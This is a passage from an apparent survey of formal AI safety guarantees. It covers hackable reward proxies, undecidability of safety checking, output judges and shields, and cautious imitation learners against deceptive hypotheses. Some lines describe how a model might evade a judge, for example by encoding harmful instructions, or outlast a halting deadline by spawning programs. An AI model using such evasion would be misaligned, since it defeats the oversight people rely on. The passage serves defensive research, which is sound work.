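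*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If there is no such pair, increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose every room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. Ignoring differences between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that rewards all rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the third room is instead worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5, above cleaning the third alone.

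In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can also choose at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a robot has three possible plans for the day and gets proxy reward only if both the kitchen and the bedroom are clean. The last row of the table shows the average result if the robot may also toss a coin.

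| Plan | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean both rooms | 10 | 10 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 8 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 |

If the robot has only plans A, B and C, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Allowing the coin toss makes it hackable, because the coin toss scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

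If the robot can mix the plans in any proportions, a non-trivial proxy is safe only if it places B exactly four fifths of the way from C to A, for example by giving A, B and C values of 20, 16 and 0. If the robot must choose one of the three plans, the designers just have to avoid putting any two in the wrong order, so they need to know much less about the true reward.

The restriction also has drawbacks. It forbids every mixture, including any that would be useful. The proxy also gives the robot no reason to prefer B to C, so if the bedroom door is locked and A is impossible, the robot may clean nothing. This loses 8 units of true reward but doesn't count as hacking, because the proxy reward has not increased.

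Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy of this kind exists for nearly any finite set of policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops as soon as two policies that were ranked differently tie. The resulting reward differs from the true one but does not reverse the order of any pair. In the example, lowering the value of B from 8 to 0 makes it tie with C, and lowering it further would reverse their order.

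*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof also requires that the policies not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. Two policies are never enough, because two points always lie on one line. A proxy for just A and C must rank them correctly, reverse them or rank them equally, and none of these gives a useful proxy that differs from the true ranking.

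### How much the restriction helps in practice

A finite set of policies can still be very large. A robot that chooses one of 3 actions in each of 20 situations has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists for this set, but not that the designers' proxy is safe. They would need to know the true reward to check that.

The impossibility result still holds under milder restrictions. Skalse and colleagues showed this for a robot that must come within some fixed amount of the best possible score, and for one that must choose one action at least 99% of the time in each situation. Both restrictions leave room for small changes to the policy in any direction. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change will increase one and decrease the other. A neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and can adjust those probabilities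 separately in each situation, allows the same changes.

A reward that covers only some of what people care about is especially dangerous. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain economic assumptions, maximising such a reward can make the true reward arbitrarily low. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which maximising a proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

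They conclude that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before use. But they acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Their definition counts any reversed pair, even if training would never find one of the two policies. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so.

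*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one based on how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. The new definition may be more useful for predicting when hacking will occur, but predicting hacking does not guarantee that a learner will avoid it.

### The right goal with a wrong picture of the world

A system with exactly the right goal still needs to predict what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis of reward hacking to systems that plan with a learned model of the world. In the paper, a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The impossibility result carries over, so if a set of policies leaves room for small changes in any direction, a model is unexploitable only if it ranks all policies correctly or in trivial cases where every policy is equally good.

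The positive result for finite sets does not carry over. The paper describes three policies that every model of the world ranks in the same order, so no model can rank them differently and still be unexploitable. This case is harmless because no model can mislead the planner. But the paper leaves open which finite sets allow an imperfect model that is still safe to plan with.

It does give a guarantee against large mistakes. Let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, over all situations and actions. The guarantee allows the model and the world to disagree about two policies, but not by more than ε on both sides. It holds if the planning horizon, meaning roughly how many steps ahead the system gives weight to, is at most

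*H* = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, *H* is 11 steps. Planning about 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a δ of about 0.0001, so the model must be a hundred times as accurate to plan about nine times as far.

This guarantee applies to any set of policies, so the designers don't have to restrict what the system can do, but they must limit how far ahead it plans and establish how accurate its model is. Accuracy is difficult to establish because δ depends on the model's worst error in any situation, including those its training data never covered.

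## Can safety be built in through approved components or filtered outputs?

Designers could build a system only from parts known to be safe, or check each output before it takes effect. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proposed both in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, which they revised for *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They start from the result that no program can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary AI system is safe. They conclude that developers should prove safety while they build a system, because proving it afterwards may be impossible.

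### Why no program can check every other program

The negative result is an application of Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, such as never opening a safe, and not properties of its code, such as being under 1,000 lines long. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has the property.

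*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. No such number exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which is that there is none at all. Anyone who certified that this program never opens the safe would have proved the conjecture.

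Any other calculation *X* can replace the search for primes. The program "run *X*, then open the safe" is safe exactly when *X* never finishes, so a perfect safety checker could also tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, making the prediction wrong. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already applied this argument to AI systems that might harm people.

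Pérez-Acle points out that it is easier to prove that a program will open the safe than to prove that it never will. Someone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will eventually see it open the safe, but no amount of waiting proves that a program will never do so. For the rule "answer every request eventually", no general method can confirm every violation either, because a program that has not answered yet may just be slow.

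### Checking only the systems one builds

The standard reply is that developers need to check only the programs they build, not every possible program. Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a thermostat limited to settings between 16 and 24 degrees never heats a room above 24. Melo and colleagues agree, and stress that their negative result applies to *arbitrary* systems.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, object that a checker for a limited collection of programs only moves the problem to deciding which programs belong to the collection. This objection is fair when the checker receives programs from unknown sources, but a designer who writes a program in a restricted form already knows that it belongs.

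A checker can also be useful even if it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that every correct rulebook for certifying safe programs leaves some out, including one only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. That program searches for a proof that the rulebook certifies it, and does something unsafe if it finds one. A correct rulebook can never certify it, so the program searches forever and does nothing else. Its users would lose very little if the checker rejected it.

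The standard reply is weaker for neural networks. Developers write a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, so they need either a proof that covers every possible parameter setting or a new check for each trained network.

Melo and colleagues point out that such a check is possible in principle for a feed-forward network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Someone could run the network on every input and test every output. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values. A 256-bit input, enough for 32 characters of plain text, has about 10⁷⁷. A machine that checked a billion billion cases per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to check them all.

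They suggest checking regions of inputs instead, since many networks follow a simple linear formula within each region. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also suggest limiting a system to something like 2⁸⁰ possible states. Even then, a million machines each checking a billion states per second would take 38 years to check them all.

Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. With a time limit of *T* steps, a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly *T* steps on that program, about as long as running it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, such difficulties were not typical and came from programs designed to defeat the checker. A trained network is not a random program, and a deceptive one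 might be more like the programs designed to defeat the checker.

### Which properties survive composition?

Melo and colleagues' main proposal avoids the final check. Designers start with a finite set of models that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every model they build from these also has the property, whatever its size.

Suppose an image classifier must express its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Its last step can be a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one in that range. Multiplying two such numbers, averaging them or subtracting one from 1 always gives another number in the range, so any combination of these operations is safe. Addition is not on the approved list, because 0.7 + 0.6 is 1.3. The bar exam model that never lowered a score for better grades can be built in a similar way, because an increasing function of an increasing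 function is increasing.

Other properties hold only in a weaker form when components are combined. If each layer of a network at most doubles an error in its input, 30 layers can multiply the error by up to about a billion. That limit is still guaranteed, but it may be too loose to be useful.

Interval bound propagation, a method for verifying networks, has a similar weakness. It uses the range of possible inputs to each layer to bound that layer's outputs. These bounds are always correct but may be very loose. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the method allows *x* − *x* to be anything from −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of *x* as independent.

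In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) tested a certification method on a network with 2 inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The method certified smaller squares inside it that covered up to 49% of its area. For the whole square, it could only guarantee an output of at least 0.0002. The method's loose bounds may not fully explain this gap, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid and may have broken the rule somewhere. Current language models are many orders of magnitude larger than this network.

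Combining harmless components does not guarantee a harmless system unless designers define "harmless" carefully. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it together. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities.

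Similar failures occur in practice. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examined updates to harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory. It tested sets of three updates in every combination, from none to all three, and found sets that were unsafe only when all three updates were applied. Testing the updates singly and in pairs would have missed these failures. A system with 30 optional components has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and over a billion combinations in total.

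Software engineers deal with this by proving what each part does under stated conditions. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that two safe program modules remain safe together if each meets the conditions that the other relies on. The proof does not depend on how either module works internally. For the two agents, a suitable condition would be that the first never passes personal data to the second. To prove this, the designers would need a precise definition of personal data that covers data the first agent has paraphrased or encoded.

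### Agents that run in loops and use tools

An agent repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result. If a check approves every payment below £100, an agent can make 10,000 payments of £99 in one night and spend £990,000. The designers can prevent this by instead blocking any payment that would take the running total above £500. The total then stays within the limit for any number of steps, because it starts below £500 and no permitted payment can take it above that.

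Melo and colleagues are especially concerned about loops that never end. A single run of a language model stops after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent can call the model again and again. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest reducing the system's reward over time, for example with

*U* = *R* − *α*e^(*βt*),

where *R* is the reward for the state reached, *t* is the running time, and *α* and *β* set the size and growth of the penalty. If *R* never exceeds 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1 per minute, *U* is negative after about 46 minutes.

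The counter is a hard constraint, but the penalty stops the system only if the system pursues *U*. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show that a trained system may pursue something else. Even an agent that stops on time can do harm before the deadline, or start another program that continues after it. Melo and colleagues themselves say that guaranteed halting only makes it possible in principle to check alignment.

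An agent limited to approved tools can still run a dangerous program if one of those tools is an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will do this if another approved tool may run forever, because the agent can wait for that tool to finish before it uses the interpreter. Many coding agents depend on interpreters, so removing them would make the agents much less useful.

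Strict limits on the agent's memory, the size of the values it stores and the running time of its tools make it possible again to predict whether the agent will make a dangerous request, if a checker can recognise one. But this prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Recognising dangerous requests is also difficult. A filter that judges a program by its first 1,000 steps misses a dangerous program altered to wait 1,000 steps before it begins. The altered program does no harm on a computer that stops every program after 1,000 steps, but it might on one that lets programs run longer.

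### Filtering outputs with a judge

Melo and colleagues also propose a simpler guarantee. A judge function *J*(*i*, *o*) returns 1 if output *o* is acceptable for input *i*, and 0 otherwise. The system calculates an output but releases it only if *J* returns 1. Otherwise, it releases a fallback output that *J* is known to accept. This works for any model that always finishes its computation, whatever its architecture or parameters.

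The proof is trivial, and it guarantees only that the judge accepts every output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge. The judge is a single comparison for a number between 0 and 1, but for medical advice it would have to recognise every harmful answer, which may be as hard as giving good advice.

Developers already use learned judges, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, to detect and block harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues cite these classifiers and note that learned methods lack a formal guarantee. Even a low error rate can be dangerous if someone searches for the errors. Suppose a judge misses 1 in 10,000 harmful outputs, independently each time. A person who makes 10,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. A capable model could do better than random attempts, for instance by writing harmful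 instructions in a code that the reader can decipher but the judge can't.

Some situations have no safe fallback output. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at 110 km/h on a motorway cannot safely do nothing, and sudden braking may cause a crash. The filter has to act earlier, while the car still has a safe option.

### Shields and constrained output layers

Control engineers solve this problem by checking where an action will lead before allowing it. Suppose a robot cart must not hit a wall, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop. If a filter starts braking when the cart is 1 metre away, the cart hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. A correct filter allows an action only if the cart will still have enough room to stop afterwards. The cart then always has a safe action left, so the guarantee holds for any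 number of steps.

In reinforcement learning, a filter on the learner's actions is called a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues described two versions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both rely on a precise rule written by the designers and a simplified model of the environment.

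A constrained output layer does the same for actions that vary continuously, by changing the learner's action as little as possible. Dalal and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), place such a layer after the policy. If the policy proposes an action *a*₀, the layer outputs

*a* = *a*₀ − max(0, (*g* · *a*₀ + *c* − *C*) / ‖*g*‖²) × *g*,

where *c* is the current value of some quantity, *C* is its limit and *g* measures how strongly the action changes it.

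Suppose a room is at 23 degrees, the limit is 24, and each unit of heating is estimated to add 0.5 degrees. If the policy outputs 4 units, the room would reach 25, so the layer reduces the heating to 2 units. But if each unit actually adds 0.6 degrees, the room still reaches 24.2.

Dalal and colleagues reported no violations of the limits in simulated physical tasks where reward penalties had failed to prevent them. This is good evidence for using a hard constraint when the limit is a number and the physics are smooth. But the layer learned *g* from data, and the formula assumes that each action threatens to break at most one limit, so the result does not prove that a physical machine would stay within its limits.

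Shields and constrained layers limit what a system does without changing its learned objective. A cart whose objective is to hit the wall will drive as close as the shield allows, and will hit the wall if someone removes the shield. A system might also find actions the shield does not cover, as the OpenAI agent did when it reached an outside chatbot.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this approach from carts and heaters to AI systems in general. A verifier must show that a system meets its safety specification in a model of the world, either by proving it or by bounding the probability of harm. This is more general than checking components for a fixed property, because the world model can describe how individually harmless steps combine to cause harm. Melo and colleagues see their proposal as support for Max Tegmark and Steve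 Omohundro's 2023 argument for building AI from components with proven safety properties.

Critics mostly question the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that developers may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, but argues that general guarantees for open-ended use are infeasible. Agarwal adds that verifying a system over a range of inputs may be easier than ensuring that the range covers the inputs it will meet in use.

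These criticisms are strongest for a general assistant. Engineers can model the physics of a braking cart and measure the model's accuracy, but nobody has a comparable model of how a million people will respond to advice. A verifier could correctly prove that advice is harmless in a model that leaves out how readers pass it on, and the advice could still do harm.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency assigned £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop such methods for particular applications.

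### How much do the impossibility results rule out?

Several recent papers argue that no such guarantee is possible for advanced AI. Two are peer-reviewed, one by Alfonseca and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and one by Melo and colleagues, who say that their paper rephrases established theorems and makes no empirical contribution. Five more are preprints, one by Franco and Gershenson and four by single authors (Pérez-Acle, Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Yao). The classical theorems these papers use are not in doubt, so their arguments depend on whether the theorems' assumptions fit the systems that developers want to certify.

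Agarwal argues that no checker can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (never rejecting a safe one) and tractable (finishing in polynomial time) all at once. For feed-forward networks, one part of the argument relies on the known result that checking safety properties is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all such networks would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This part is well founded, but it doesn't rule out efficient checks for special kinds of network.

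The other part is much weaker, because the proof applies only to checkers that see just a system's answers, and a developer also has the parameters. Agarwal's example is a rule that outputs 1 when *x* > θ, for inputs between 0 and 1, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that tests finitely many inputs may fail to distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, because the two rules differ only on inputs between those values. A checker that reads θ can tell them apart immediately.

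In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a single finite system can be checked, but uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. That would matter if developers needed one method for every configuration and every safety rule, but a company that sells one model of thermostat needs a proof only for that model.

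He also proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a system that rewrites itself will remain safe after its next change. From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the theorem assumes that the rewriting method turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A thermostat that learns a new setting between 16 and 24 degrees every night can keep changing forever without heating the room above 24. Designers could try to restrict a more capable system's changes in the same way, but they would need a rule as clear as the temperature limit.

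*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Even if that is true, some properties of the system's behaviour can be certain. For example, if its only output passes through a sigmoid, the output will be between 0 and 1, even if nobody can predict the exact number.

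*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claims. It presents five separate impossibilities and says that a computer check of its main theorems is still in progress. One claim is that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But designers don't pick policies at random. Convolutional networks also have measure zero among networks with freely chosen parameters, because many of their parameters must be exactly equal, yet engineers reliably produce them by building that equality into the architecture.

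Yao also claims that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means that a single bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a policy is safe. The result assumes an architecture that can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on some large set of inputs. A safety constraint is meant to prevent this. The restricted thermostat cannot answer "heat" at 30 degrees, whatever its parameters, so anyone can certify it by reading the upper limit on its settings.

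## Can a learner be safe when its hypothesis space contains unsafe members?

Designers who cannot remove every unsafe hypothesis from a class can still control how the learner uses its hypotheses. An ordinary learner picks one hypothesis that fits the data and follows it everywhere. A more cautious learner keeps all the hypotheses that fit, acts where they agree, and abstains or asks for help where they disagree. An unsafe hypothesis can then stay in the class without controlling the learner's actions, as long as a good one stays in too.

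### Learners that abstain

Suppose the robot that leads people out of buildings has two rules left after training, "follow the exit sign" and "head for the east wall". It walks when the rules agree and stops when they disagree. It never goes the wrong way, because the exit-sign rule is always right. But in a building where the rules disagree on half the inputs, it stops half the time.

A learner that must never make a mistake becomes impractical with a larger class. Kivinen showed in 1990 that such a learner needs exponentially many examples even to learn rectangles. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows a small error rate. Its learner receives *n* labelled training examples and *n* unlabelled new inputs, which may come from a completely different source. It first finds a rule *h* that fits the training examples. It then searches the class for another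 rule that also fits them but disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. It refuses to answer wherever the two rules differ, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule. This takes at most 1/ε rounds, because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

The correct rule is in the class and fits the training examples. If *h* answered more than a fraction ε of the new inputs incorrectly, the search could have found the correct rule and would not have stopped. The learner also never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses other inputs from the same source.

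For a class of VC dimension *d*, let

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε\* of inputs from the new source and refuses at most a fraction ε\* of inputs from the training source. A similar theorem covers new inputs that an adversary picks after seeing *h*.

For the thermostat's threshold rules, with δ = 0.01, a million examples of each kind give an ε\* of about 1.1%. Under the ordinary PAC bound, about 4,130 examples were enough for a 1% error, but that bound covered only inputs from the training source. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes, no learner can avoid a loss that scales as √(*d*/*n*). For a network with a VC dimension of a trillion, ε\* exceeds 1 until *n* reaches about 270 trillion.

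The theorem does not limit refusals on the new inputs, because the learner should sometimes refuse most of them. If 30% of the new inputs are of kinds that never occur in training, the learner may refuse all of them. For inputs at most ten times as common in the new setting as in training, refusals cannot exceed ten times ε\*, or about 11%.

The learner also needs the new inputs in advance. Otherwise, an adversary who found a single mistake in *h* could submit that input repeatedly, and the learner would have no sign that anything was unusual. A hospital could recheck a day's lung scans together and notice a cluster from a new disease, but a robot at a junction has to choose immediately. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below 10%, ignoring constants.

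### Imitating the most cautious hypothesis

A learner that acts in the world changes the situations it will meet next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and can hand any decision back to that person. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the effects of past mistakes, but the guarantee in this paper does not.

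Each hypothesis is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. It starts with a prior weight, which the learner updates whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, the learner

1. ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it,
2. gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it, and
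3. uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the demonstrator operates a chemical plant, α is 0.02, and four hypotheses have weights of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. The learner drops the last hypothesis because its weight is less than α times the total weight of 1, or 0.02.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Open the valve | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
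| Second | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The learner opens the valve with probability 0.05, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.65. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three hypotheses by weight and open the valve about 65% of the time.

If the third hypothesis is true, the operator would open the valve only 5% of the time, and the averaging imitator would open it 13 times as often. The cautious learner opens it by itself 5% of the time, and the operator sometimes opens it when asked, which brings the total to 8.25%. As long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, the probability of any action is at most (1 + the probability of asking) times the operator's probability. These factors can multiply over many steps, so the safety guarantee also depends on questions becoming rare.

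If the true hypothesis gives a disastrous action a probability of 0, this learner will never take that action by itself, even if a deceptive hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. The deceptive hypothesis can only make the learner ask more questions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume that the class contains the demonstrator's true policy. Let *w* be its prior weight and |*A*| the number of possible actions, and let

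*s* = |*A*| × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

They prove three main results. The third holds only if an action has the same effects whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

- With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true policy is always among the hypotheses that the learner keeps.
- If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is at most *s*.
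- Take any bad event that would happen within *t* steps with probability *p* if the demonstrator made every decision. The probability that it happens under the learner, while the true policy is always among those kept, is at most

*t*²*s* / [log(*t*²*s*/(27*p*)) − 3 log log(1 + *t*^(2/3) *s*^(1/3) / (3*p*^(1/3)))]³.

This limit falls to 0 as *p* falls to 0, but extremely slowly. With two actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, *s* is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Guaranteeing a probability below 1% over 1,000 steps would require *p* to be less than about 10^(−34,000,000), assuming natural logarithms. The theorem shows that such a guarantee can exist without restarts, but its numbers are of no practical use.

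The second result means that the probability of asking approaches 0, although the total number of questions may be infinite. Designers have to set α well below *w*, so *s* grows roughly as 1/*w*⁴. Halving the true policy's prior weight therefore makes the limit about 16 times as large. Letting the learner watch the demonstrator first can help, because each observation that contradicts half the competing hypotheses roughly doubles the weight of the true one.

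The method did far better in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, where it imitated an employee who chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients. It had 531,441 hypotheses about her choices, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the learner averaged about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 needed a recommendation, and no client quit. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, *s* would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. These results suggest that the theorem is very pessimistic, at least for a small problem that includes the true policy.

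The assumption about the true policy is harder to meet with a real person. Cohen and colleagues say the assumption is unrealistic in many settings and they have no general method for estimating *w*. If the true policy is missing from the hypothesis space, the remaining hypotheses may all agree on a harmful action, and the learner will take it without asking. Similarly, the robot arm became confident in a wrong goal because it could not represent the person's real one.

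Cautious imitation could also restrain a system that pursues a reward. Developers often penalise such a system for departing from an imitator's behaviour. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 gives a disastrous action a probability of 1, and all the others give it a probability of 0. An averaging imitator gives the action a probability of 0.001, so always taking it incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large reward could outweigh. A cautious imitator gives it a probability of 0, which makes the penalty infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sums up the cautious rule as "Don't do anything I might never do", but acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a serious drawback.

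### How many questions would it ask?

Michael Cohen presented the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer inside a learner could achieve. He argued that the class could contain the true policy because a computer running the imitator could be larger than the person it models.

Paul Christiano replied with a case in which the number of questions has to grow as 1/*w*. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, only one of which is right, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 wrong hypotheses imply the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action is wrong. The learner cannot tell the dangerous decision from the false alarms, so it has to ask every time. If the learner is modeling a person, 1/*w* could be enormous. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's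 weight and a model of the person takes a million bits, *w* is 2^(−1,000,000).

Cohen accepted the example but thought it very unlike the real world, where most wrong hypotheses would fail on the first few observations, long before they could each cause a disagreement in turn. After that, the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight, which could be far smaller than 1/*w*.

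Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed an algorithm based on that ratio. In the simplest version, every hypothesis predicts either 0 or 1 with certainty. The designers know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses for each prediction. It outputs the prediction with more weight if the lead is greater than ε or if no surviving hypothesis disagrees. Otherwise, it asks for the answer. A lead greater than ε would remain even without the malign hypotheses.

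When the two sides are nearly equal, each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. This can happen only about log₂(1/ε) times before that weight falls to around ε. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so there can be about ε/δ further questions. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰ and δ is 2⁻¹⁵, that makes about 42 questions, compared with 32,768 for 1/δ.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for people who act deterministically. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow as (ε/δ)², or 1,024 in this example. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the learner would never stop asking. This repeats the universal prior argument, since malign hypotheses may have shorter descriptions than the true one.

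Kosoy suggested changing the prior to remove that advantage. A hypothesis about the world needs a set of physical laws and a rule for finding the learner's observations within the world those laws describe. Under her proposal, simpler laws still get more weight, but the rule gets a reasonable weight if it is easy to compute, even if its description is long. A simulated civilisation would then gain little by offering a shorter rule. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect the malign and true hypotheses similarly, so that the ratio of their weights would stay roughly the same.

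### Could a neural network do this?

A neural network has no explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Christiano compared training a network to searching for a single best hypothesis, and expected efficient systems to run only one most of the time. Running many would multiply the computation needed for each decision, by about ε/δ in Kosoy's scheme, which is 32 with the numbers above.

Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points. She also suggested training, for each prediction, a rival network that makes the opposite prediction. If the rival fits the data almost as easily, the learner should ask. She hoped a learner would not have to find every hypothesis, only avoid missing the true one, but said she was nowhere near a solution.

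Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) calls the general method a "consensus algorithm". A developer could run the same training procedure 100 times with different settings and let the system act only when all 100 networks agree. If at least one network is always correct and not malign, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the output.

Different training runs can easily share a fault. The CoinRun agents generally ran to the right when the coin was elsewhere, so 100 of them would probably have agreed on the wrong move. Networks that differ only in their random starting points may therefore provide much less protection than one would expect from their number. A network that can block the output could also do so at the worst moment. Christiano worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same time, just when people needed them, whereas Kosoy's proof assumes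 that asking is always safe.

Demski mainly wanted to define the problem that such methods should solve. A rich class contains some malign programs, and a powerful search returns only programs that score very well, but some malign programs also score very well. Demski wants an argument showing that this overlap between malign and high-scoring programs is impossible or extremely unlikely. He thinks many researchers instead try to refute particular stories about how a mesa-optimizer might arise, which would not rule out other ways.

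A formal argument needs a definition of the programs to exclude, and Demski calls a definition "tight" if it includes all the dangerous ones, even if it also includes some harmless ones. Programs that make errors on new data would be a tight definition, since any change to harmful behaviour after training is an error, and learning theory already studies such errors. But a guarantee that errors are rare still allows one at a critical moment, so he suggests weighting each error by its importance. Other candidates are programs that do a lot of computation after training and programs that explicitly represent a goal, but Demski says it is not yet clear that either definition is tight. The Sokoban network supports his doubt about explicit goals, because it plans but researchers have not found an explicit objective in it.

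### Is imitation dangerous at all?

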